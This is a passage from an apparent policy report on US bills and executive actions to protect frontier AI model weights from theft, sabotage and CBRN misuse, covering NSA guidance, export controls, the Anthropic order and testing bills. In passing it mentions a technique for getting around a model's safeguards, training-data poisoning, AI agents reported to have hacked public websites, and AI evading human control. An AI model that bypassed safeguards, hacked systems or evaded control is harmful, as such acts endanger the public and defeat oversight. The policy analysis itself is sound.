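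A company has trouble doing some of these things alone. It can check a job applicant's references, but it can't search intelligence files for the applicant's contacts with a foreign service or grant a security clearance. RAND's study of model weights had graded defences by the kind of attacker they could stop, and the bill's phrase "levels of security" suggests a similar approach. The fourth and fifth items cover when a company needs the government's help and what that help would involve.

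S. 5616 was based on the assumption that a developer could protect its weights if CISA wrote good enough standards. If the strongest foreign intelligence services can defeat any defense a private company can build, fining the company will not protect the weights, and Congress would want to know that before imposing a duty to protect them.

A government site would also have serious drawbacks. AI companies employ many foreign scientists who might not get clearances. Security procedures slow work, and hosting the most capable models would give the government great control over them. The sponsors did not have to resolve these issues, because the bill only called for a description. It provided no money and chose no location, and the words "if any" allowed the NSA to conclude that no system needed so much government involvement.

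### The sponsors' case for the bill

The sponsors talked mostly about China. In *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025), Gottheimer's office described a threat of espionage and theft. It also claimed there was evidence that DeepSeek had used illegal distillation to take insights from American models. Moolenaar said that "the U.S. must win the AI race", and LaHood warned against letting adversaries "steal, exploit, or weaponize American innovation". Neither LaHood nor his colleagues mentioned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

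Theft for commercial or military advantage is a good reason to protect AI, but the bill's definition reflects a different concern, the spread of weapons expertise. Staying ahead of China means guarding the best models, whatever they can do, while a mediocre model with one dangerous weapons skill may deserve more protection than a more capable model without it if the aim is to keep that expertise from spreading. The sponsors' public case rested on staying ahead of China, so a later drafter could remove the CBRN wording without contradicting anything they had said.

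Under the bill, the NSA would have written strategies and best practices, and each company would have decided whether to follow them. The bill would not have implemented any standards, although the release also said it would protect AI systems "by implementing cybersecurity standards".

### Three versions in the intelligence committees

H.R. 3919 went to the House Intelligence Committee the day it was introduced. Five months later, the legislative tracker congress.wiki (2025) still listed no further action. But the committee also writes the House version of the Intelligence Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets policy for the spy agencies, and it included the playbook provision in that bill.

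On 28 November 2025 the committee reported its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), H.R. 5167, with the playbook as section 411. It kept the definition of covered AI word for word, including the CBRN example. It also kept all five elements, the study of a government site and the clause on regulation, but removed emergency planning from the plan for the site. It gave the NSA more time, with a first report due after 180 days and a final one after a year. It also told the NSA to consult other agencies as appropriate, including the Commerce Department's export control bureau and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models.

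Senators Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, had introduced their own version nine days earlier. AGORA's *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), a copy of the bill in a public database of AI laws, shows that it has the same capability definition and CBRN example. But it calls for "security guidance" instead of a playbook, and it omits both the study of a government site and the question of how much government involvement high security would need. It also omits the clause on regulation, which the senators had little need for because their bill didn't mention government oversight.

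Kelly and Young kept much of H.R. 3919's practical content in S. 3202. In H.R. 3919, protecting weights, vetting staff, controlling network access and countering espionage were parts of a hypothetical government project. S. 3202 required the guidance to include them as strategies for AI in general, which would probably have been more useful to companies. The bill also required classified materials for briefing service providers, so the NSA could have warned them about threats it couldn't describe in public.

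Their bill added sabotage, which the House bills did not cover. Unlike a thief, who copies a model and usually leaves the original working, a saboteur damages or changes the original, for example by slipping corrupted data into its training so that it misbehaves later. The guidance would therefore have covered the AI supply chain, including the data, software and computing systems that go into a model.

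ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems* reports that Young wanted to preserve American leadership by protecting critical technology from theft or compromise. Kelly stressed how much defense, intelligence, infrastructure and the economy depend on AI. As in the House, the sponsors based their case on competition and national strength, and the CBRN example stayed in the definition.

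The Senate Intelligence Committee's own yearly bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), or S. 2342, called for a research test-bed but no playbook. The committee's July 2025 report described a section directing the NSA's centre to set up the test-bed, where the government would work on AI security with researchers and the companies that build frontier models.

By late November, the House committee wanted a playbook with a study of government-run AI development, the Senate committee wanted a test-bed, and two senators wanted guidance. Congress resolved these differences in the annual defense bill. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) contained the final Intelligence Authorization Act as Division F, which included section 6601. The Senate approved the bill on 17 December, and it became Public Law 119-60 the next day.

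### What section 6601 requires

Section 6601 amends the earlier law on the NSA's AI Security Center and adds a new task to the centre's list: developing security guidance to defend AI from theft by "nation-state adversaries". According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), the NSA's director must identify three things:

- vulnerabilities in advanced AI, especially those that make it hard to protect from theft or sabotage;
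- parts of the supply chain or of a product's development that would help an adversary make progress on AI or tamper with American systems;
- strategies for dealing with adversaries' cyber threats, from spotting them to recovering afterwards.

The table compares this with the bill that LaHood introduced.

| | H.R. 3919 (June 2025) | Section 6601 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **What the NSA writes** | An "AI Security Playbook" | Security guidance |
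| **AI covered** | Advanced AI whose theft would pose a grave threat in the NSA director's judgment, such as systems that match experts in CBRN matters | "Advanced artificial intelligence technologies", with no definition and no mention of CBRN |
| **Adversaries** | Nation-states and other highly resourced actors | Nation-state adversaries only |
| **Harms** | Theft | Theft and sabotage |
| **Government-run site** | The NSA must describe a hypothetical one | No mention |
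| **Work with outsiders** | The NSA must consult developers, researchers and a federally funded research centre | The NSA may collaborate with agencies, researchers and companies on a voluntary basis |
| **Reports to Congress** | After 90 and 270 days | None |
| **Publication** | Includes a public version | The NSA must publish, but may do so at a classified level |
| **Duties on AI companies** | None | None |

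Much of the wording follows the Kelly-Young bill, including its focus on supply chains and its list of steps from identifying a threat to recovering from it. The director may also provide computing resources to outside partners working on AI safety and security, which seems to be what remains of the Senate committee's test-bed.

H.R. 3919 would have required the NSA to approach AI developers, but developers wouldn't have had to respond. Section 6601 makes this contact "voluntary" for the NSA as well, so its director could write the guidance without visiting any AI company.

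Section 6601 says that the director "shall publish" the guidance, but the purpose is to share it at "unclassified or classified levels" with whichever agencies, researchers and companies the director considers appropriate. A classified document sent to five companies might satisfy this requirement. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed list of weak points at AI companies would be useful to a spy. H.R. 3919 handled this by requiring a public version and allowing a classified annex.

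### Why the CBRN definition disappeared

None of the main accounts of the final law explains why the negotiators cut so much. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes section 6601 in one sentence and does not mention the playbook. *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, by the law firm WilmerHale, lists notable AI measures that negotiators left out but does not include the playbook. The listed measures were more contentious. One would have blocked state AI laws and lacked support in both parties. Another would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips and reportedly met strong opposition in the White House.

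The government site was easy to drop in a compromise. It had supporters on the House committee, but Kelly and Young had already left it out, and the Senate committee had never proposed it. The definition's removal is more puzzling, since section 411 and S. 3202 both contained it only weeks before the final bill. Perhaps the negotiators thought that voluntary guidance did not need a precise definition. They may also have wanted to spare the NSA from officially deciding which companies' models were dangerous. These are guesses, and someone may simply have wanted a shorter section.

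The first of these explanations would be a fairly good reason. A definition matters most when it determines whether a company has broken the law. In voluntary advice, a looser phrase such as "advanced artificial intelligence" has the advantage that a developer can start protecting a model before anyone has measured how useful it would be to a weapon-maker. The NSA can also still write about CBRN risks.

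Section 6601 omits H.R. 3919's requirement that the NSA consider which capabilities would make a model's theft most serious. A company with a limited security budget could have used the NSA's findings to decide which of its models to protect most. Section 6601 allows the NSA to give the same advice for every advanced model, whether it writes advertisements or designs viruses.

The narrower list of adversaries also weakens the connection with weapons. A rich criminal gang or a well-funded terrorist group could have been a threat actor under H.R. 3919, but section 6601 leaves them out. This may matter little in practice, because defences that work against a foreign intelligence service should stop most weaker attackers too. Still, the section does not direct the NSA to consider a non-state group that wants a model to help make a pandemic weapon, the danger Alstott stressed to the senators in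 2023.

The removal of the deadlines may turn out to be the most important change. If H.R. 3919 had become law on the same day as section 6601, the NSA would have had to send the intelligence committees a progress report by 18 March 2026 and a final report by 14 September. Section 6601 sets no deadlines, so committee members can ask about the guidance at hearings or in private, but they have no date by which to expect an answer.

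### Security standards in defense contracts

Section 1513 of the same law comes closer to a binding rule. It directs the Department of Defense to develop cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it buys. WilmerHale describes the result as a risk-based framework, which the department must try to develop with industry and universities. According to Kraus, the standards will then become requirements in all relevant procurement contracts. Section 1512 requires a security policy for all the AI systems the department uses.

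A contract can bind a company as firmly as a regulation, since a supplier that fails to meet a promised security standard may lose the contract or face a claim for damages. But a company can choose whether to sign, so a developer that dislikes the standards can refuse to sell to the department, and one with no interest in military customers can ignore them.

This may leave out few of the leading companies. Kraus reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to put the world's leading AI models on every unclassified and classified network in his department. If he succeeds, most major American developers will be suppliers. A small company with a specialised biology model is much less likely to be a supplier, even if its model would be more useful to a terrorist.

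The section also has a different purpose from the playbook. The Congressional Research Service describes the section's requirements as a way to reduce the risk of using AI in the department's systems. The military needs to know that nobody has tampered with the models it relies on and that they won't leak military secrets. The public's concern about weapons is about model weights wherever they are, including copies the military will never use.

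These purposes overlap, because many of the controls that stop an outsider from altering a model also stop the outsider from copying it. Much depends on what the department writes into its contracts. If it requires a developer to secure the systems on which it trains and stores its models, everyone benefits, since a company often sells much the same model to the army and to the public. If the standards apply only to the copy on the department's own servers, a thief can try to steal the developer's copy instead.

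Kraus doubts that the Pentagon will apply all of the law's safety provisions as cautiously as Congress intended, because its AI strategy treats moving too slowly as the greater risk. He makes an exception for cybersecurity, where he thinks the Pentagon and Congress appear to agree.

### Has the NSA written the guidance?

The NSA has published several documents on AI security since the law took effect, but none is clearly the guidance that section 6601 requires. In March 2026, the NSA and allied agencies released advice on AI supply chains. CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* says the advice covers training data, models, software, hardware and outside services, and risks such as corrupted data and attacks that extract private information from a model. This overlaps with the parts of section 6601 on supply chains and sabotage. But the advice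 addresses risks to organisations that use AI, so a developer trying to protect its model weights from foreign spies would need different guidance.

The supply chain document also belongs to a series that began before section 6601 became law. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* places it after publications from September and December 2025. On 30 April 2026, the NSA (2026) joined Australia's cyber agency and others in publishing the next document in the series, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which gives advice on AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It is also mainly for users of AI.

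The joint NSA, CISA and FBI advisory on distillation deals more directly with theft, but it covers only one way of taking a model's abilities. A company could follow it carefully and still leave its weights vulnerable to theft by a dishonest employee.

The NSA may have already given companies something in secret, as section 6601 allows, and outsiders would have no way to tell. Such secrecy fits poorly with the law's purpose of spreading good practice, because universities and small companies that aren't on the NSA's list of recipients would not benefit.

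President Trump has given the NSA similar work by executive action. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directed the NSA and several departments to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days to help secure the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, staging mock attacks, helping to vet staff, improving data centre security, and doing joint research on security problems that companies can't tackle alone.

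The memorandum restores some of what Congress took out of the playbook. H.R. 3919 would have had the playbook cover what the government would need to do for the highest levels of security, and the memorandum offers help with several of the same tasks, such as vetting. It also orders a plan for government computing facilities with high security requirements. These differ from the site in H.R. 3919 because they are meant to give national security agencies enough computing power, and the memorandum doesn't propose moving private AI development into them. The memorandum doesn't mention CBRN weapons. It creates no rights that anyone can enforce, and a later president could withdraw it.

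The NSA is also getting closer to the companies through model testing. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, August 2026) reported that the agency was taking a key role in the government's new voluntary testing programme. Its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. If the NSA tests most leading models, it will have better evidence about their weapons capability than H.R. 3919 would have given it, but section 6601 does not require it to use that evidence in the guidance.

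By November 2026 the centre had been renamed the *Super Intelligence Security Center*, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI. The NSA's page for the centre includes theft among the dangers to AI systems. But the centre's stated mission is to promote secure AI in national security systems and among defense contractors, which does not seem to cover purely commercial developers. Section 6601 is broader and refers to AI technologies in general.

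### The defense bill for fiscal 2027

Congress has not finished its next defense bill, but both intelligence committees have written new yearly bills to accompany it. The Senate committee reported its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) on 20 May 2026, and the House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its version in July. The House committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, said the House version had a "particularly strong focus on the global AI race".

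*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by October the full House had passed a defense bill, while the Senate's version had only reached the Senate Armed Services Committee. On 8 December 2026 the House Armed Services Committee released a 4,110-page final text. The House Rules Committee planned to take it up the next day, according to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026). Smith adds that the chambers seemed to be on different paths because the Senate wanted to combine the defense bill with other legislation, including money to keep the government open after that Friday.

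As of that evening, neither chamber had passed the final text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), and section 6601 remained in force as Congress wrote it in 2025. The bill again contains an Intelligence Authorization Act as its Division F, which is the most likely place for any change to the NSA's task, such as a deadline or a return of the CBRN definition. The part on military research includes a pilot programme for automated tools that protect data in AI systems, but it imposes no security duty on developers.

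## Can export control law protect models that could help make weapons?

Export control law can stop an American company from handing a dangerous model to a foreign buyer, but it does much less to prevent theft. Unlike section 6601, it binds companies, and violations can bring criminal and civil penalties. In 2024, members of the House proposed extending export controls to AI systems that make CBRN weapons easier to build. Their bill failed, but the Commerce Department has since used its existing powers on AI models twice, issuing a rule in January 2025 that it never enforced and an order in June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide.

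### How export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the government to require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items. Whether a company needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the planned use.

If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A company that needs a licence to send a file to Paris may therefore need one to show it to a French engineer in San Francisco, unless the engineer is a permanent resident.

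BIS can require one company to get a licence without first writing a general rule, by sending it a private notice called an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS may do this for activities that could involve the development of weapons of mass destruction, and that it has often used this power to restrict chip exports to China. So export law already has a weapons test, but it concerns what the recipient may be doing, not the model's own ability to help make weapons.

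Export licensing does little to stop theft directly, because a spy who copies weights from a server will not apply for a licence, and the company he steals from has not chosen to export them. Export controls can still make theft harder indirectly, by keeping copies out of places where they would be easy to steal or by making good security a condition of sending them abroad.

### The ENFORCE Act

Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the ENFORCE Act on 8 May 2024. His co-sponsors were Susan Wild, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi; the last two later sponsored the NSA playbook bill. The committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) argued that BIS lacked clear authority over AI systems themselves, so a leading American company could sell its most powerful system to China without applying for a licence.

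U.S. Congress' *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (2024), a bill, borrowed heavily from Biden's executive order. It defined a "covered artificial intelligence system" as one that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security and foreign policy, or that someone could foreseeably modify to do so. The first example of such a task was making it much easier for "experts or non-experts" to create, obtain or use CBRN weapons. The others were automated hacking and evading human control.

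McCaul's group added "experts" and so covered a model that helps a trained weapons scientist, which the order's example had left out. They also set no minimum size, so a small virology model could qualify. A system could qualify before anyone had seen it do anything dangerous if it closely resembled models that had unexpectedly developed dangerous abilities. As in the order, a model with safeguards could still qualify.

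The Secretary of Commerce would have had to replace this temporary definition by regulation within a year, after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and considering "technical and non-technical factors". The Secretary could have dropped the CBRN wording and used a computing threshold instead.

The bill would have let the President, acting through Commerce, require licences for exporting covered systems, including their weights. It would also have let him control what Americans did with such systems anywhere in the world, including activities that "may support" the systems' design, development, production or use. In the committee's modest example, BIS could require AI companies to carry out security checks before working with laboratories linked to the Chinese military.

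Read literally, the wording goes much further and could cover training inside the United States. A company that trains a covered model in Texas is an American company supporting its development, so Commerce could perhaps have required a licence for the training and made protection of the weights a condition. The sponsors did not describe the bill this way, and a court might have confined the power to activities with some foreign connection. But this is the only part of the bill that might have led to a domestic security requirement, since no clause directly required developers to protect anything.

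The Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race Against China* defended the bill as a clarification that would impose no new controls and merely confirm that BIS's authority extended to weights. The bill would indeed have imposed no new controls by itself, because companies would have had no new obligations until the government used the power. But saying that it merely confirmed BIS's authority over weights understates the effect of the clause on Americans' activities.

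The committee amended the bill and approved it by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024. LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024) lists that vote as the last action, and the bill died when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

Ten days later, BIS put model weights under export control anyway, under existing law. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, dealt mostly with advanced chips. One reason it gave for the new control on weights was that a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences might give non-experts protocols for making weapons and help them fix their mistakes.

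Like S. 5616, though, the rule used computing power to determine which models it covered. BIS also left out any model trained with less computing power than a developer would need to match the best published model. The threshold could therefore rise as open models improved, and the rule would not cover a small biology model, however dangerous it was.

For the models it covered, BIS (2025) required a licence to send weights to any country. Companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries and territories could do without one if they kept the weights out of China and other places under an American arms embargo, and stored them in a facility that met detailed security conditions. BIS would normally refuse applications to send weights to companies based anywhere else. Among the conditions were these:

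- The data centre had to meet the government's strictest general standard for cloud services, with a yearly check by an outside assessor.
- The operator had to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used.
- The operator had to limit how fast data could leave through every interface that gave access to the weights, even indirectly.
- The operator had to vet staff before giving them unescorted access, and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of an embargoed country.

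The limit on data leaving the facility relies on the weights being far larger than a chatbot's answers. A connection with only enough capacity for answers would take a very long time to carry the whole model. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that interface to a narrow set of functions and secure it against extraction.

These conditions were far more specific than S. 5616, which left the whole subject to CISA. But they applied only to companies that used the exception for weights or joined a related programme for data centres buying American chips. A developer that did neither, and kept its weights in the United States, had no duty under the rule to protect them from theft.

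No company ever had to meet the conditions, which were due to take effect in January 2026. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rest of the rule, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) called the rule a burden on innovation and an insult to countries placed in a second tier. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told his staff not to enforce it.

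The announcement did not repeal the rule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that Commerce had only begun the repeal process and that the rule's text was still in the federal code. Commerce formally repealed the rule in November 2026, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes new controls that month on chips and on data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Commerce's announcement of those controls (BIS, 2026) does not mention model weights.

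### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

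The reported reason was hacking, not CBRN weapons. A company, reportedly Amazon, had told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards that exposed its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Reuters obtained the letter, and Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere might use Anthropic's models.

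The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as saying the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a narrow technique that had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government did not publish its evidence.

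Commerce lifted the licence requirement in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable became available again the next day. DW reported, citing a letter seen by Reuters, that Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for security risks and address them.

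At a July House hearing covered by S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Other departments had not reviewed the order, and he said the law did not require such a review for these letters. He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### Did Commerce have the authority?

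The order worked in that a company obeyed it within hours. It is much less clear whether the order was lawful, mainly because Commerce treated use of a model as an export.

Rozenshtein considers weights the best fit for export control, because they are the technology itself. A customer who uses a model remotely receives its answers but not its weights, and BIS had long held that using software remotely is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026, the House had passed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

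Commerce could answer that enough access to a model amounts to a transfer, because it makes distillation (copying the model through its answers) possible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The mere possibility of distillation seems no better a reason to treat access to a model as a transfer.

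Lutnick also chose odd legal grounds. One was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerned military intelligence users in particular countries, but his order covered foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

The ENFORCE Act would have given Commerce clearer legal authority. Its definition named automated hacking as well as CBRN weapons, its licensing power explicitly covered model weights, and its clause on activities that support a system's "use" or "operation" could plausibly have covered a service for foreign customers. But it would not have improved the process, because it did not require Commerce to publish evidence, explain a decision or lift a restriction once a company had fixed the problem. Gregory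 Meeks, the senior Democrat at the July hearing, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters, which the bill would still have allowed.

The case for legislation is therefore stronger than the case for this bill. In its statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls for a standard way to evaluate models and for remedies in proportion to the problem.

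A similar order over biological weapons would restrict only foreigners, so a company able to check nationality could lawfully keep serving a would-be terrorist who was an American citizen. It would also do little to prevent theft. Lutnick's order restricted who could use Mythos and Fable, but it did not make their weights harder to steal from Anthropic's servers.

### Objections over publication, foreign staff and trade

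In the diffusion rule, BIS controlled only closed weights and expressly exempted "intentional publication". This left an obvious gap, because a company that could not sell its weights to a Chinese laboratory could lawfully post them online for anyone to download, including that laboratory. The exemption makes sense for a model that is already public, but less sense for a dangerous one that its developer has not yet released.

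The ENFORCE Act, as introduced, had no such exemption. It also let Commerce require licences for items outside existing controls, so the department might have tried to stop a developer from publishing a covered model. That would have invited a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. The government would probably have a stronger case for restricting a model that tests showed could help someone make a weapon than for restricting large models in general, which is a good reason to use a capability test.

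SIIA (2024), a software trade association, told the committee that licences don't suit AI at all, because they are designed for fixed products, whereas AI systems are "constantly learning and adapting" and engineers keep adjusting them. This is overstated, because a model's weights normally stay the same until the developer trains a new version. Frequent new versions would still be a nuisance if each needed its own licence, but Commerce could license a family of models together.

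Foreign staff are a more serious problem. A strict control on weights would shut many foreign researchers out of their own companies' models. Rozenshtein points out that these would include some of the people needed to fix whatever worried the government. The diffusion rule avoided this by exempting permanent, regular employees of companies based in the United States and its listed partners. Lutnick made no such exception at first and had to add one two weeks later.

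An exemption for employees would also cover a spy on the staff. But nationality is a crude way to identify spies, since a foreign intelligence service can also recruit Americans. The diffusion rule's data centre conditions, which were based on a person's past employers and continuing ties, were more sensible. A company applying them would lose less talent than under a ban on foreigners, and would also screen out some citizens.

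CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that strict controls may also encourage foreign buyers to switch suppliers and other countries to develop their own models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. Both arguments are strongest against blanket bans like the one in June, which cut off every foreign customer from two general-purpose models. A control limited to the weights of models with proven CBRN abilities would reduce trade much less, because most foreign customers pay for a model's outputs and don't need its weights.

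## How do bills built on testing and audits treat weapons capability and stolen weights?

Since September 2025, members of Congress have proposed several bills that rely on government testing of AI models or outside audits of their developers. Most treat weapons capability and stolen weights as separate problems. Under the testing bills, the government would learn more about weapons risks, but no one would clearly be required to protect weights. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would require large companies to protect theirs, but it would determine which companies are covered by computing power, revenue and spending. An outline from November 2026 seems to come closest to matching a model's protection to its danger. Congress has passed none of these proposals.

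### Testing by the Department of Energy

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, on 29 September 2025. It covers any AI system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the figure the Romney group had used. Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and give the department the materials it needed, which could include a model's code, training data and weights.

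The bill avoids one of the problems with S. 5616, because its coverage doesn't depend on anyone outside the company having access to the model. Its definition of a developer includes someone taking steps to start a training run. A company could still argue that a purely internal model is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", but that is a weaker argument than the one S. 5616 would have allowed.

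The department would test how likely a system was to be involved in an "adverse AI incident", as defined in the bill. These incidents include a risk of "weaponization" by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, loss of human control, threats to infrastructure, and serious harm to civil liberties and labour markets. The bill does not mention CBRN weapons. "Weaponization" could mean using a model to design a virus or using the model itself to attack computer networks. Officials might well read the word broadly, because the department's national laboratories know a great deal about nuclear weapons, but a later energy secretary could focus the programme on labour markets instead.

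Testers would have to use jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) at least as strong as those they expected from real attackers. This would give the government a better idea of what a thief could do with a stolen copy than testing the model without jailbreaks would. The tests would still understate the danger somewhat, because a thief can also retrain the model.

This bill gives the department less power than Dean Ball's complaint about a "federally mandated veto point" suggests. A company could not release a covered system unless it was taking part in the programme and supplying what the department requested. But the bill sets no pass mark and does not let officials block a model because it did badly, so a company that cooperated fully could release a model that testers had found very useful to a bioterrorist. Ball has a better point about delay, since officials could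 keep requesting material and a company would break the law if it released a system before supplying it.

The bill would fine violators at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. That is much tougher than S. 5616, which capped fines at $1 million a day. But the new bill does not specify which official would seek the fine.

S. 2938 does not require developers to protect their weights from theft. It might even make theft a little easier, because the department could demand a copy of the weights and the bill has no rule on how to store it. Even if the copy were safer in a nuclear weapons laboratory than in the company's own data centre, a spy could try to steal the weights from either place.

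A link between test results and security could have come later. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including standards and licensing requirements based on the test results. The secretary could recommend strict security for the models most useful to weapon-makers, but Congress would have to pass another law to make the recommendation binding. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

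The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A year later, its sponsors were still pressing for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). They told Senate leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and cited recent cases of AI agents hacking into public websites. Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee, has a separate draft with Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune.

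### Testing by the NSA

In June 2025, Josh Gottheimer co-sponsored the playbook bill, under which the NSA would advise companies. Targeted News Service reported that on 18 September 2026 he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make NSA testing of companies' models mandatory.

The fullest account of the bill, in Mills's *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026), is short. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to give the NSA full access before release. The agency would test whether the models could be useful in cyberattacks or help someone develop chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Mills does not list nuclear weapons, though the omission may only be shorthand.

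The NSA already leads a voluntary testing programme under President Trump's June 2026 executive order. LawAI says the programme evaluates offensive cyber capabilities, so Gottheimer's bill would make testing compulsory and extend it to weapons capability. Gottheimer objected to the order as soon as it appeared. In the *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, his office acknowledged that responsible companies had worked well with the government after Anthropic announced Mythos, but added that "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm".

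Compulsory tests make sense because the company least likely to volunteer may be the one whose model most needs testing. Choosing the NSA to run them is more debatable. It is an obvious choice to judge a model's hacking ability, but it has no similar reputation in virology and would probably have to borrow experts from elsewhere in the government.

Mills mentions no duty to protect weights, no penalty and no power to stop a release. If the bill has none of these, the NSA might discover that a model could help a novice make a chemical weapon, yet only be able to advise the company to guard it carefully. The agency could add what it learned to its guidance under section 6601, but companies are free to ignore that guidance. As with S. 5616, the tests would also come too late to prevent a theft during training.

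Gottheimer introduced the bill three days after Solender reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson planned no action on AI before a six-week recess that would last until after the November election.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Two members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), have instead proposed that a company write its own plan for managing extreme risks, publish it, and pay outsiders to check its work. They first proposed this in June 2026 in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that also covered jobs, fraud, research and free speech.

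The draft applied to companies that had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and earned more than $50 million the year before. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish risk plans and hire a government-licensed verifier, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The verifier would have checked whether the company followed its plan and whether the plan was good enough.

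The draft's definitions treated CBRN weapons and stolen weights separately. Help with a CBRN weapon was a type of "catastrophic risk", while unauthorised access to a model's weights was a "critical safety incident". The draft would also have given a firm legal basis to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center would have examined safeguards against the use of AI for CBRN weapons and, as a separate task, developed voluntary security standards against dangers such as model extraction. The cybersecurity part of the draft called for a report on the security of model weights and data centres.

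DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft has supporters from both parties, but that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of the draft into a shorter bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

### Which companies the FRONTIER Act would cover

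The bill sorts developers into three tiers by size. Each tier has its own duties and all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier developer** | Has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of its release, and report serious incidents, including theft of weights |
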